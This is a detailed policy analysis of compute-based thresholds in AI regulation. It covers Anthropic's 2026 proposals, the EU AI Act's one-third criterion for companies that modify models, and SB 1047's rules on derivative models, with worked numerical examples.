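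Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. Its rules would apply to developers of models "requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP", the same level as the EU's systemic-risk threshold. They would cover only developers that also have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic added that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

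By October, the company was showing lawmakers a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's report that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as the June framework translated into legislative language. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* lists competing proposals: the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, and a Senate draft from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

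On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five proposed rules for federal legislation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the same day. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), his main complaint was that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models. He argued that the rules would favour the established laboratories by burdening smaller firms and independent developers, which are less able to absorb the cost.

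If the legislation keeps the scope that Anthropic set out in June, most of this objection fails. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be over the compute threshold, but it would have no duties unless it also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes the same financial tests. The objection would be much stronger against a bill that dropped these tests, or against the EU's threshold, which has none. Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is far below the largest models, but that alone doesn't show that models at that level are harmless. In SB 53, California found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that it might then need more legislation.

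Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, reportedly said during the dispute that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of the models from a leading laboratory, which is a good argument for a lower one. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under the state laws with even one model above the threshold, but it would have no legal duty to publish a transparency report for the others.

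The reported statement came without an accounting method, and so close to a threshold the method can decide the answer. Take a hypothetical model with these stages:

| Stage | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 1.2 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| Generating rollouts | 0.9 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^26 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.6 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 |

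The model's developer could truthfully report less than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training or of parameter updates. The model would probably still be a frontier model under the state clause, because rollouts are part of the computing for reinforcement learning. A developer that counted only each version's own training, and left out the base model, would get a far lower figure that no state would accept. Unless we know how the compute was counted, McCandlish's statement is weak evidence about how many Claude models the state laws cover.

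McCandlish's figure is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's figure of 10^27. Counting rollouts and synthetic data differently might explain a gap of 20% or 30%, but probably not a factor of ten. Sacks may have meant only the very largest models from any company, while McCandlish was talking about most of one company's models. Neither figure was reported with the training records an outsider would need to check it.

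Anthropic's proposed scope has no counting rule either. "Requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP" plausibly includes later training, because the finished model couldn't exist without it. By the same logic, it includes compute that a company inherits from another developer's model. Suppose a large software company spends $2 billion a year on AI research but has never trained a large model itself. It downloads a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with 10^22. The result required more than 10^25 FLOP, so the company may be a covered developer, unless "develop" means training from scratch. The financial tests would exempt a small firm that did the same, but not this company. A federal law would need a sentence like California's on which compute counts, and another on which company it is attributed to.

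Amodei's November proposals raise the question of when training ends. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable model to help improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, starting when it finishes training an advanced model. Under the EU's lifecycle rule, a provider can keep training the same model for years, so training may have no clear end date. A legislature that adopted the waiting period would have to decide whether each update starts a new wait or only the original run does. If only the original run counted, a developer could wait out the period with an early version and then do most of the training.

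California may make the compute count less important before Congress settles on a number. On November 18, the state published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature applied those standards to every developer regardless of compute, they would cover both Case A and Case B from the first run.

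## The EU one-third rule for companies that modify a model

In the EU, a provider that keeps training its own model adds all the compute to one running total. A different rule applies when an unconnected company trains the model further. The AI Act mentions in a recital that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but no article specifies when such a company becomes a provider, with a provider's duties. The European Commission set out a legal test and a numerical threshold for this in its 2025 guidelines.

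### The legal test and the number

A downstream modifier is a company that modifies a model but is neither the original provider nor working for it. Under the guidelines, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if its work leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission drew on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

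A company would struggle to apply this test directly, because there is no agreed measure of generality and no agreed amount of change that counts as significant. The Commission therefore added an indicative criterion. It considers a modifier to be a provider if

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

"Indicative" means that the number is evidence about the legal test and doesn't replace it. A modification that uses more than a third of the original compute might change the model very little, while one that uses far less might change it a lot, and the modifier could then be a provider despite being below the threshold. The European Commission is less careful in its own FAQ, where it states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied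 on the FAQ would therefore check only its compute.

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of compliance professionals, treats the legal test as the overarching rule. The wording of the guidelines supports this reading. But neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and it would be awkward for the Commission to fine a company for following its own FAQ.

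A modifier has duties only if it also places the modified model on the EU market. The Commission reads this broadly to include offering the model in a chatbot or an app, and using it internally for work that is essential to a service for other people. The modified model must also still be general-purpose. A firm that uses 40% of the original compute to narrow a model to speech transcription probably has no duties under these rules.

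The type of base model also affects what the modifier counts. A modifier of an ordinary model counts only the compute used for parameter updates, while a modifier of a systemic-risk model uses the broader cumulative count, which includes generating private synthetic data. Suppose the modifier's training takes 25% of the original compute and generating such data takes another 17%. The total is 25% if the base is an ordinary model, which is below the one-third threshold, and 42% if it is a systemic-risk model, which is above it.

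### Why the Commission chose a relative threshold

The Commission's argument for a fraction, and against a fixed number of FLOP, follows from the formula for training compute. If the original developer trained P parameters on D tokens, and the modifier trains the same parameters on another d tokens, then:

modification / original = (6 × P × d) / (6 × P × D) = d / D

When the modifier trains all the weights of a dense model, the number of parameters cancels out, so the modifier meets the criterion if it used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

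Suppose a company fine-tunes two models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 100 billion, on the same 1 trillion tokens. If each model was originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning takes 10% of the original compute in both cases, but that is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP for the small model and 6 × 10^23 for the large one. Under a fixed threshold of, say, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, only the work on the large model would count as significant, although the company used the same data for both. The Commission wanted to treat models equally regardless of size and to avoid discouraging companies from modifying small ones.

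For two models of the same size, the one-third threshold takes more compute to reach if the original model was trained on more data. Suppose two models have 10 billion parameters each, but one was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 30 trillion. A modifier that adds 2 trillion tokens uses 67% of the original compute with the first model and under 7% with the second. This difference might be reasonable if new data has less effect on a model that has already been trained on a lot. But if the new data covers a subject missing from both models' original training, the second model's longer training is a poor reason to expect a smaller change.

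The Commission links the threshold to the purpose of each duty. A modification this large should change the model enough that authorities and companies building on it need new documentation. It also probably took a lot of data, which matters for the copyright policy and the public summary of training content. For systemic-risk models, the Commission considers that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the risks. These are reasons for having a threshold, but they don't explain why it should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The Commission bases the figure on an expectation of significant change, while Pistillo and Villalobos at least derived their 15% from a scaling law, though that derivation has weaknesses.

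### When the modifier doesn't know the original compute

A company that modifies a model can calculate a third of the original compute only if it knows the original figure, which the original provider doesn't have to publish. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers record computational resources in the technical documentation they keep for the authorities. The separate documentation for companies that build on the model includes its intended tasks, input and output formats and training data. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt from preparing either set.

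The guidelines set fallback thresholds for a modifier that can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model.

| Base model | A third of its real compute | Fallback | Effect of not knowing |
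|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25, systemic risk | 1.27 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Line 3.8 times lower |
| 8 × 10^24, ordinary | 2.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Line 80 times lower |
| 2 × 10^23, ordinary | 6.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Line half as high |
| 6 × 10^24, designated as systemic risk | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Line 1.7 times higher |

The first base model is the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP to it and knows the original figure has added 13%, which is below the one-third criterion. If the company doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the same added compute exceeds the fallback, and the company has the full duties of a systemic-risk provider. The fallback is lower than a third of the original compute for nearly every base model, because most general-purpose models took more compute than the threshold for their class. The last row, a designated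 model below 10^25 FLOP, is an exception.

One argument for a strict default is that, without it, a modifier could avoid the duties by not asking about the original compute. The default encourages the modifier to ask, and to make a serious estimate if nobody answers. That estimate is easy for many open-weight models, because their developers publish both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. But the original provider can refuse to disclose the figure, and a company that sells its own fine-tuning services has some reason to refuse. The modifier then faces a much lower threshold because of someone else's decision.

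The modifier must also know which fallback applies. This depends on whether the base model is a systemic-risk model, which usually depends on the compute figure the modifier doesn't have. The two fallbacks differ by a factor of 100.

The criterion divides one compute estimate by another, and each can be off by the permitted 30%. If a modifier calculates a share of 30%, the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 56%.

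### Fine-tuning through an API

Many companies never receive the weights of the model they customise. They choose the training data and upload it through an API (a connection between two companies' software), and the original provider runs the training on its own machines and keeps the resulting model.

In a footnote to the guidelines, the European Commission says that whether the provider or the customer has modified the model should be assessed case by case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the provider will usually count as the modifier if the customer fine-tunes through an API, and the customer will usually count as the modifier if it downloads the weights and trains them itself.

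This makes sense for most of the duties, because whoever holds the weights can test the modified model, restrict access to it and withdraw it, while an API customer may not know how much compute its order took. The weakness is that the provider may know little about why the customer chose its data or how the customer plans to use the model.

How the compute counts also depends on who modifies the model. Suppose a provider has trained a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a customer orders fine-tuning that takes 6 × 10^23. If the provider does the fine-tuning, its total rises to 1.01 × 10^25, so it has a systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission. If the customer downloads the weights and does the same training itself, the finished weights could be identical, but the provider's total stays at 9.5 × 10^24. The customer has added only about 6%, well below a third of the original compute,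 so neither company has to notify the Commission.

### What a modifier has to do

For an ordinary general-purpose model, a modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties. Its technical documentation must cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary must cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU. Endal and colleagues call these duties manageable and note that companies often keep such records for other reasons. A modifier that releases its model under a genuinely open licence doesn't need the documentation or the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

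If the base is a systemic-risk model, the modified model automatically counts as one too. The modifier then has the full systemic-risk duties, and its notice to the Commission must include its compute figure and how it estimated that figure. The modifier can contest the classification, but it has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't accept mitigations, even strong safeguards, as a reason to exempt a model.

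The section on modifications in the European Commission's FAQ is misleading. It describes the duties as limited to documenting the changes and the new training data, without mentioning that this limit doesn't apply to the systemic-risk duties. The April 2025 draft of the guidelines, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, was clearer. In that draft, the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, expected a modifier with systemic-risk duties to redo the risk assessment for the whole modified model, using whatever information about the original was available.

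That could be difficult for a company that knows little about how the original developer trained and tested the base model. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick recommends that providers and licensees divide their responsibilities by contract. A contract can oblige the original provider to hand over its compute figure and test results, but a company that downloads open weights under a standard licence has no such contract to negotiate.

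The original provider keeps its duties for the original model, so two companies can have duties for closely related weights. Their deadlines may also differ. Providers that released a model before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules should apply immediately to a third party that significantly changed such a model after August 2, 2025. The modifier might therefore have to document its changes to a model that has no official documentation yet.

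### The April draft and the gap below 10^25

The AI Office first proposed fixed thresholds for companies that modify a model. The final guidelines replaced these with the relative threshold and changed several related rules.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP added | More than a third of the base's compute |
| Systemic-risk base | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP added | More than a third of the base's compute |
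| Ordinary base, but the sum passes 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties, if the modifier knows or should know the base's compute | No such rule for modifiers |
| Large changes by the original provider | Can create a distinct model | Always the same model |
| Legal form | Presumption | Indicative criterion |

The first limit was low because it was a third of the draft's threshold for a general-purpose model, which was 10^22 FLOP. A hundred H100 chips at 50% utilisation could do that much training, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, in less than a day. For a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the final rule allows about 100 times as much. The final rule keeps the draft's approach only in its fallbacks, which are still set at a third of a legal threshold.

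The wording changes in the last two rows of the table also matter. An indicative criterion is weaker than a presumption, under which a modifier above the threshold would have needed evidence to avoid the duties. The original provider can also no longer create a new model by fine-tuning its own. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, notes that the compute threshold for new models now applies only to downstream companies.

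Under the draft, a company would also have taken on the systemic-risk duties if it modified a base model without systemic risk and brought the combined compute above 10^25. The AI Office argued that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model's systemic risks, because the original provider had no duty to do so. The modifier section of the final guidelines omits this rule, which creates a gap.

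Suppose the base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of which is 2.67 × 10^24. Another company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. The company has added only 31% of the base model's compute, so it doesn't meet the one-third criterion. The original provider's own model is still below the threshold at 8 × 10^24. On the numbers alone, no provider is responsible for the modified model, although it exceeds the threshold.

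Another company adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to the same base. This is 37.5% of the base model's compute, so the company becomes a provider, and the status of its model depends on whether the inherited compute counts. If it doesn't, the model has 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the company only has to document its changes. If it does, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the full systemic-risk duties apply. Including the inherited compute fits the guidelines better, because their annex counts the training of inherited weights. On that reading, the second company has the full set of duties and the first has none, although the compute they added differs by only 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

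The gap affects only base models within a narrow range of training compute. A modifier that uses no more than a third of the base model's compute can bring the total to at most four-thirds of that compute, so the total can exceed 10^25 FLOP only if the base model took more than 7.5 × 10^24.

The Commission could try to close the gap with the legal test. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, with no exception for modified models, so pushing a model over that threshold looks like a significant change in systemic risk. The argument is good, but a company could fairly reply that it had relied on the one-third threshold in both the guidelines and the FAQ. Designating the model as a systemic-risk model wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because there would still have to be a provider to carry out the duties.

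Under the draft's route, a small company that fine-tuned a base trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would have taken on the full systemic-risk duties by using little more than 1% of that compute. That weakness may be why the Commission dropped the route. The route also would not have applied to a company that couldn't reasonably have known the base's compute, whereas the final fallbacks set a stricter threshold for such a company.

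### Three companies in a row

Several developers often modify an open-weight model in turn. Suppose training a base model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and three firms then independently train it further, one after another. Each adds 30% of the compute used to train the model it received.

| Stage | Added | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Base | | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Firm 1 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| Firm 2 | 1.95 × 10^24 | 8.45 × 10^24 |
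| Firm 3 | 2.54 × 10^24 | 1.10 × 10^25 |

The guidelines compare each modification with "the original model". That phrase is clear when only one company modifies the model, but here it could mean at least three things.

| Meaning of "original model" | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model each firm received | 30%, not a provider | 30%, not a provider | 30%, not a provider |
| The first base | 30%, not a provider | 39%, provider | 51%, provider |
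| The latest model that has its own provider | 30%, not a provider | 39%, provider | 30%, not a provider |

On the first reading, the three firms together more than double the base model's compute and take the total past 10^25 FLOP, but none of them becomes a provider. A longer chain of firms could keep adding compute this way indefinitely.

The second reading prevents this, and "original" is a natural word for the first model in a chain. But the threshold stays fixed as the chain grows. After ten modifications, a firm could add a few per cent to the compute of the model it received and still exceed a third of the first model's compute. That change might be trivial, though the rule is supposed to identify significant ones.

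The third reading probably fits the structure of the guidelines best. Firm 1 doesn't become a provider, so the base model's developer is the only provider before Firm 2, and Firm 2's compute is compared with the base model's. Firm 2 adds more than a third of that compute and becomes the provider of its own model. That model is then the original for Firm 3, which adds slightly less than the threshold of 2.82 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 8.45 × 10^24). But this reading leaves the final model, which took 1.10 × 10^25 FLOP, without a systemic-risk provider.

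Under every reading of the rule, no provider has to document Firm 1's training data. Firm 2 may become a provider, but its duties for an ordinary model cover only its own changes. The Commission could fix this by requiring a new provider to document all training since the last model that had a provider, but Firm 2 might not be able to get that information.

### Which companies come near the line

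Many companies that build on another firm's model fall far below the one-third threshold because they don't train the model at all. Endal and colleagues describe two such companies. One is an IT company that sells a chatbot platform based on OpenAI's GPT-4. It writes instructions for the model and connects it to customers' documents so it can look up answers. The other is Unique AI, a Swiss company whose software for banks and insurers links several model calls together and turns questions into database searches. Neither company changes the model's weights, so they add no training compute, and neither considers itself the provider of a general-purpose model.

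These are the companies' own assessments, and the article cites no regulator's confirmation of them. One author's firm advised the IT company. Still, the conclusion is sound for model duties. The IT company decided to keep technical documentation as a precaution.

A company can still take on other duties without adding any compute. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre with corporate members, gives the example of a firm that licenses a general-purpose system and uses it to rank job applicants. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system because it has changed the system's purpose, and the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. These rules cover the product built around a model and use a separate concept of "substantial modification", which compares a changed system with its original safety assessment. General-purpose systems usually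 have no such assessment, so, as CERRE notes, the comparison doesn't directly apply to them. The one-third rule does have a baseline, which is the original model's training compute.

Companies that do retrain a model also tend to use far less than a third of the original model's training compute, as did the developers of the fine-tuned families in Pistillo and Villalobos's plot. To exceed a third of the training compute of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a company would need to run 1,000 H100s for about ten months at 50% utilisation.

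### Objections to the threshold

The most serious objection is that the threshold misses modifications that make a model more dangerous but use little compute. Endal and colleagues report that people raised this during the public consultation. They cite an academic classification in which fine-tuning, distillation and altering a model's parameters to defeat its safeguards can all be substantial modifications. A company that fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals could change the model's risks considerably while adding far less than 1% of the original compute.

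The Commission's reasoning provides a partial answer. It holds that the original provider can't foresee the effects of a very large modification, which implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones. The provider should then include those effects in its risk assessment before it releases the weights. Attempts to strip the safeguards from open-weight models are predictable, so the original provider should reasonably plan for them. But this works only if the original provider has a duty to assess systemic risk, and providers of ordinary base models have no such duty. What a provider can foresee also depends more on the kind of training than on the amount. A modifier with an unusual private dataset could use very little compute and still produce effects that the original provider didn't foresee.

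The threshold can also be too low, mainly because of the fallback of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for ordinary models. A small company could reach that in about eight days with a hundred H100s at 50% utilisation. If the base model's undisclosed training compute is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the modification used only 0.4% as much. The light duties make this less of a problem, but the company still has to do the paperwork for a change that the Commission would consider insignificant if it knew the base model's compute.

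The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects more companies to become providers as they use more compute to modify models. In the draft guidelines, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification at that time significantly changed systemic risk.

This is a fair reply to the complaint that the rule covers almost nobody. A threshold can be useful before anyone reaches it, and companies can plan around it. But the threshold rises with the base model's training compute, so more companies will cross it only if the compute used for modifications grows faster than the compute used to train base models. The reply also doesn't address risky modifications that use little compute, which stay below the threshold however much compute other companies use.

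For now, Endal and colleagues suggest that businesses choose between two approaches. A cautious company would document every adaptation as if it might bring provider duties. A more pragmatic one would assume it has those duties only if it exceeds the compute threshold or has clearly altered the model's behaviour, generality or risks, and would prepare to defend that judgement. The cautious approach costs little for an ordinary model but would be expensive for a systemic-risk model, because the duties then extend far beyond documentation.

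### Guidance and enforcement in 2026

The one-third criterion appears not to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's publication page dates the guidelines to July 18, 2025 and lists no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) instead gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose AI, April 28 and July 18. However, the compute threshold and open-source exemption it describes match the 2025 text, so these are probably the same guidelines with the wrong dates. Its account of the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, mentions no change to the rule for modifiers.

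The AI Office has also published a longer FAQ on the Act. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the FAQ's answer on modified models takes into account how much the company modified the model and its operational control over the resulting system. This is consistent with the footnote on control over the weights, and it gives an API customer another argument that the original provider is responsible.

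In the same FAQ, the European Commission confirms that it can change the threshold for systemic risk without new legislation. Raising the threshold could lower the line for some modifiers. If it rose from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a base model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would normally no longer count as a systemic-risk model. The line for a modifier that knew the base's compute would stay at 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. For one that didn't know, the line would fall from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, although the duties above it would be much lighter.

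Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expects these to intensify, and is keeping its formal powers for cases where discussions fail. This approach suits a rule with so many open questions, because a company near the one-third threshold can ask which figure to use before it trains. But private answers won't help other companies with the same question unless the Commission also adds them to the guidelines.

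## SB 1047 and fixed thresholds for derivative models

A year before the EU settled on a third of the original compute, California's legislators proposed a similar share and then replaced it with a fixed number of operations. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Because other people can fine-tune a published model for purposes its developer never intended, the drafters had to decide how much of that work the original developer should be responsible for.

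### The early text and the 25% amendment

The first versions of the bill made developers responsible for derivatives of their models, however much training another company added. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March 2024 text required developers to take safeguards against critical harms from derivative models as well as from their own. They also had to set reasonable requirements for the companies that made derivatives, and hold a model back if an unreasonable risk remained. If a developer published a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and another company trained it with 5 × 10^26 more, the first developer would still have been responsible for the result, although the other company had used 82% of the total compute.

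By early June, the bill had been amended so that a model stopped being a derivative once another company had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original training compute. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi thought this fixed the bill's biggest problem, because a developer would be responsible only where it had done most of the work. He still wanted the bill to make clear that "fine-tuning" included further training in the style of pre-training.

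The amended bill also required developers who made fine-tuning possible to give fine-tuners enough information to tell whether they had passed the 25% threshold. The EU's one-third rule imposes no such duty, so it needs fallback thresholds.

The amendment settled when a model stopped being a derivative, but not whether it then became a "covered model", with duties attached. Suppose a company added 3 × 10^25 operations to a model that had taken 1.1 × 10^26. That is 27%, so the result was no longer a derivative. It was covered only if its training had taken more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. If the inherited compute didn't count, the new model fell below the compute threshold and neither company was responsible for it. thezvi assumed that responsibility passed to the fine-tuner, which was surely the intention.

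### The change to a fixed line

The amendments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) replaced the share with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. A covered model fine-tuned with at least that much compute became a new covered model, and the fine-tuner became responsible for it. The amendments also addressed a loophole in the earlier text, which counted an unmodified copy as a derivative and exempted derivatives from most duties, even if the original developer owned the copy. A developer could have copied its own model to different hardware and claimed the exemption.

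The committee doubted that the new threshold was in the right place. The original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning of up to nearly a third of the original compute, and the committee wasn't sure this was possible. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI reported that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the original data. This shows that an amount of compute far below the threshold can have visible effects. It doesn't show that 200,000 tokens can make a safe model dangerous, because a change in behaviour can be as harmless as a new writing style. The committee's answer was to let a state body update the thresholds from 2027.

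In August, the legislature added a condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi notes that many of the changes in this last round followed suggestions from Anthropic. He also lists a requirement that a single developer do all the fine-tuning that counts toward the threshold. Under that requirement, if two unrelated companies each added 2 × 10^25 operations in turn, both would stay below the threshold.

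### Covered models and their derivatives

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had two routes to a covered model:

1. A developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million.
2. A developer created it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million.

Both costs were to be calculated from average cloud prices at the start of training or fine-tuning. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could change the two compute figures by regulation, but not the dollar amounts.

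A "covered model derivative" was any of four things:

1. an unmodified copy of a covered model;
2. a copy with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, made after training;
3. a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million;
4. a copy combined with other software.

The second class would include a copy connected to new tools, since the bill treated tool access as a post-training modification. The third class matters most for counting compute, and the legislature seems to have made a mistake in it.

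### Who owed what

The original developer had duties for both the covered model and its derivatives, but some of those duties applied only to derivatives it controlled.

| Original developer's duty | Derivatives it reached |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity; ability to shut the model down; incident reports within 72 hours | Those the developer controlled |
| Written safety protocol, including tests of derivatives | All |
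| Reasonable care to prevent critical harms and to make harms traceable to the model | All |
| No release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |

For a developer that published its weights, the lower three rows mattered most. The developer didn't have to shut down or monitor copies on other people's computers. But before publishing, it had to consider what those people could do with the model, including removing its safeguards.

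A fine-tuner above the threshold became a developer with its own full set of duties, which started before the fine-tuning began. It had to have a safety protocol, run tests, get an independent audit every year from 2026 and send a yearly statement to the Attorney General. A fine-tuner below the threshold had no duties under these provisions, even if it had spent $29 million on fine-tuning.

The original developer kept some responsibility for models fine-tuned past the threshold. Its protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way, but the fine-tuner had the day-to-day duties for the new model.

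The text of SB 1047 also doesn't settle whether fines for a fine-tuned model would be based partly on the cost of the original training. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the compute "used to train the covered model", and up to 30% for later violations. If a company spent $30 million fine-tuning a model that had cost $150 million to train, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $3 million if only the fine-tuning compute counted, and $18 million if the original training compute counted too.

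### Modifications that fit neither definition

The second route applied only if the base was already a covered model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company downloads it and trains it with another 5 × 10^25. The second route does not apply, because the base is below 10^26. A regulator could argue that the first route applies because the finished model took 1.4 × 10^26 operations in total. But SB 1047, unlike SB 53, had no sentence adding later training to the original run. It also defined a developer as someone who had used enough compute themselves, and neither company had. The model would most likely not have been covered. If the base had taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations and met the cost condition, the same 5 × 10^25 could have made the second company a developer.

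The cost conditions created two more gaps. A copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million isn't in any of the first three classes of derivatives. The third class requires a cost above that amount, and the first two cover only unmodified copies and copies with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning. The copy might enter the fourth class if somebody builds it into a product, but the weights alone aren't in any class. The other gap is above the compute threshold. Fine-tuning with 4 × 10^25 operations for $8 million costs too little to create a covered model, but it uses too much compute for the result to count as a derivative.

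The error probably dates from August. The June text put all fine-tuning of up to 3 × 10^25 operations in the third class, whatever it cost. The legislature then added the same $10 million condition to both definitions:

- New covered model: at least 3 × 10^25 operations **and** over $10 million.
- Derivative, as written: at most 3 × 10^25 operations **and** over $10 million.
- Derivative, as probably intended: less than 3 × 10^25 operations **or** at most $10 million.

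The bill's wording required a derivative to pass the cost test. But if a model has to pass two tests to become a new covered model, failing either one should leave it a derivative.

The size of the gaps depends on the price of compute. thezvi cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million in 2024, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. The table applies a price of $100 million and a later, hypothetical price of $20 million to a covered base of 10^27 operations.

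| Fine-tuning compute | At $100 million per 10^26 | At $20 million per 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | $1,000: neither | $200: neither |
| 2 × 10^25 | $20 million: derivative | $4 million: neither |
| 4 × 10^25 | $40 million: new covered model | $8 million: neither |
| 6 × 10^25 | $60 million: new covered model | $12 million: new covered model |

The third class is empty once 10^26 operations cost less than about $33 million, because 3 × 10^25 operations then cost less than $10 million. thezvi expected compute to become that cheap by January 2027.

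Neither he nor the bill's defenders read the definition this literally. He assigns cheaper fine-tunes to the original developer, and the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model. A court might have agreed with them, since the bill required a liberal interpretation in line with its purposes. Even under the literal reading, the original developer could have been liable, because a critical harm included one that a covered model "materially enabled", and a published base model arguably enables whatever its fine-tuned copies do. Still, a regulator would most want the definition to cover the cheapest modifications, because almost anybody can afford to strip a model's safeguards.

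### Fixed and proportional lines compared

Suppose two companies publish covered models, one trained with slightly over 10^26 operations and the other with 10^27. Suppose also that compute prices are high enough that any fine-tuning near the compute threshold also meets the cost condition.

| | Base of 10^26 | Base of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Final bill: 3 × 10^25 | 30% of the base | 3% of the base |
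| June text: 25% | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

The two thresholds are equal for a base model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Below that size, the fixed threshold is more lenient to the fine-tuner, and above it, stricter. A company that adds 5 × 10^25 operations to the smaller base exceeds both thresholds. If it adds them to the larger base, it exceeds the fixed threshold but is far below 25% of the base's compute, and so also below the EU's one-third threshold.

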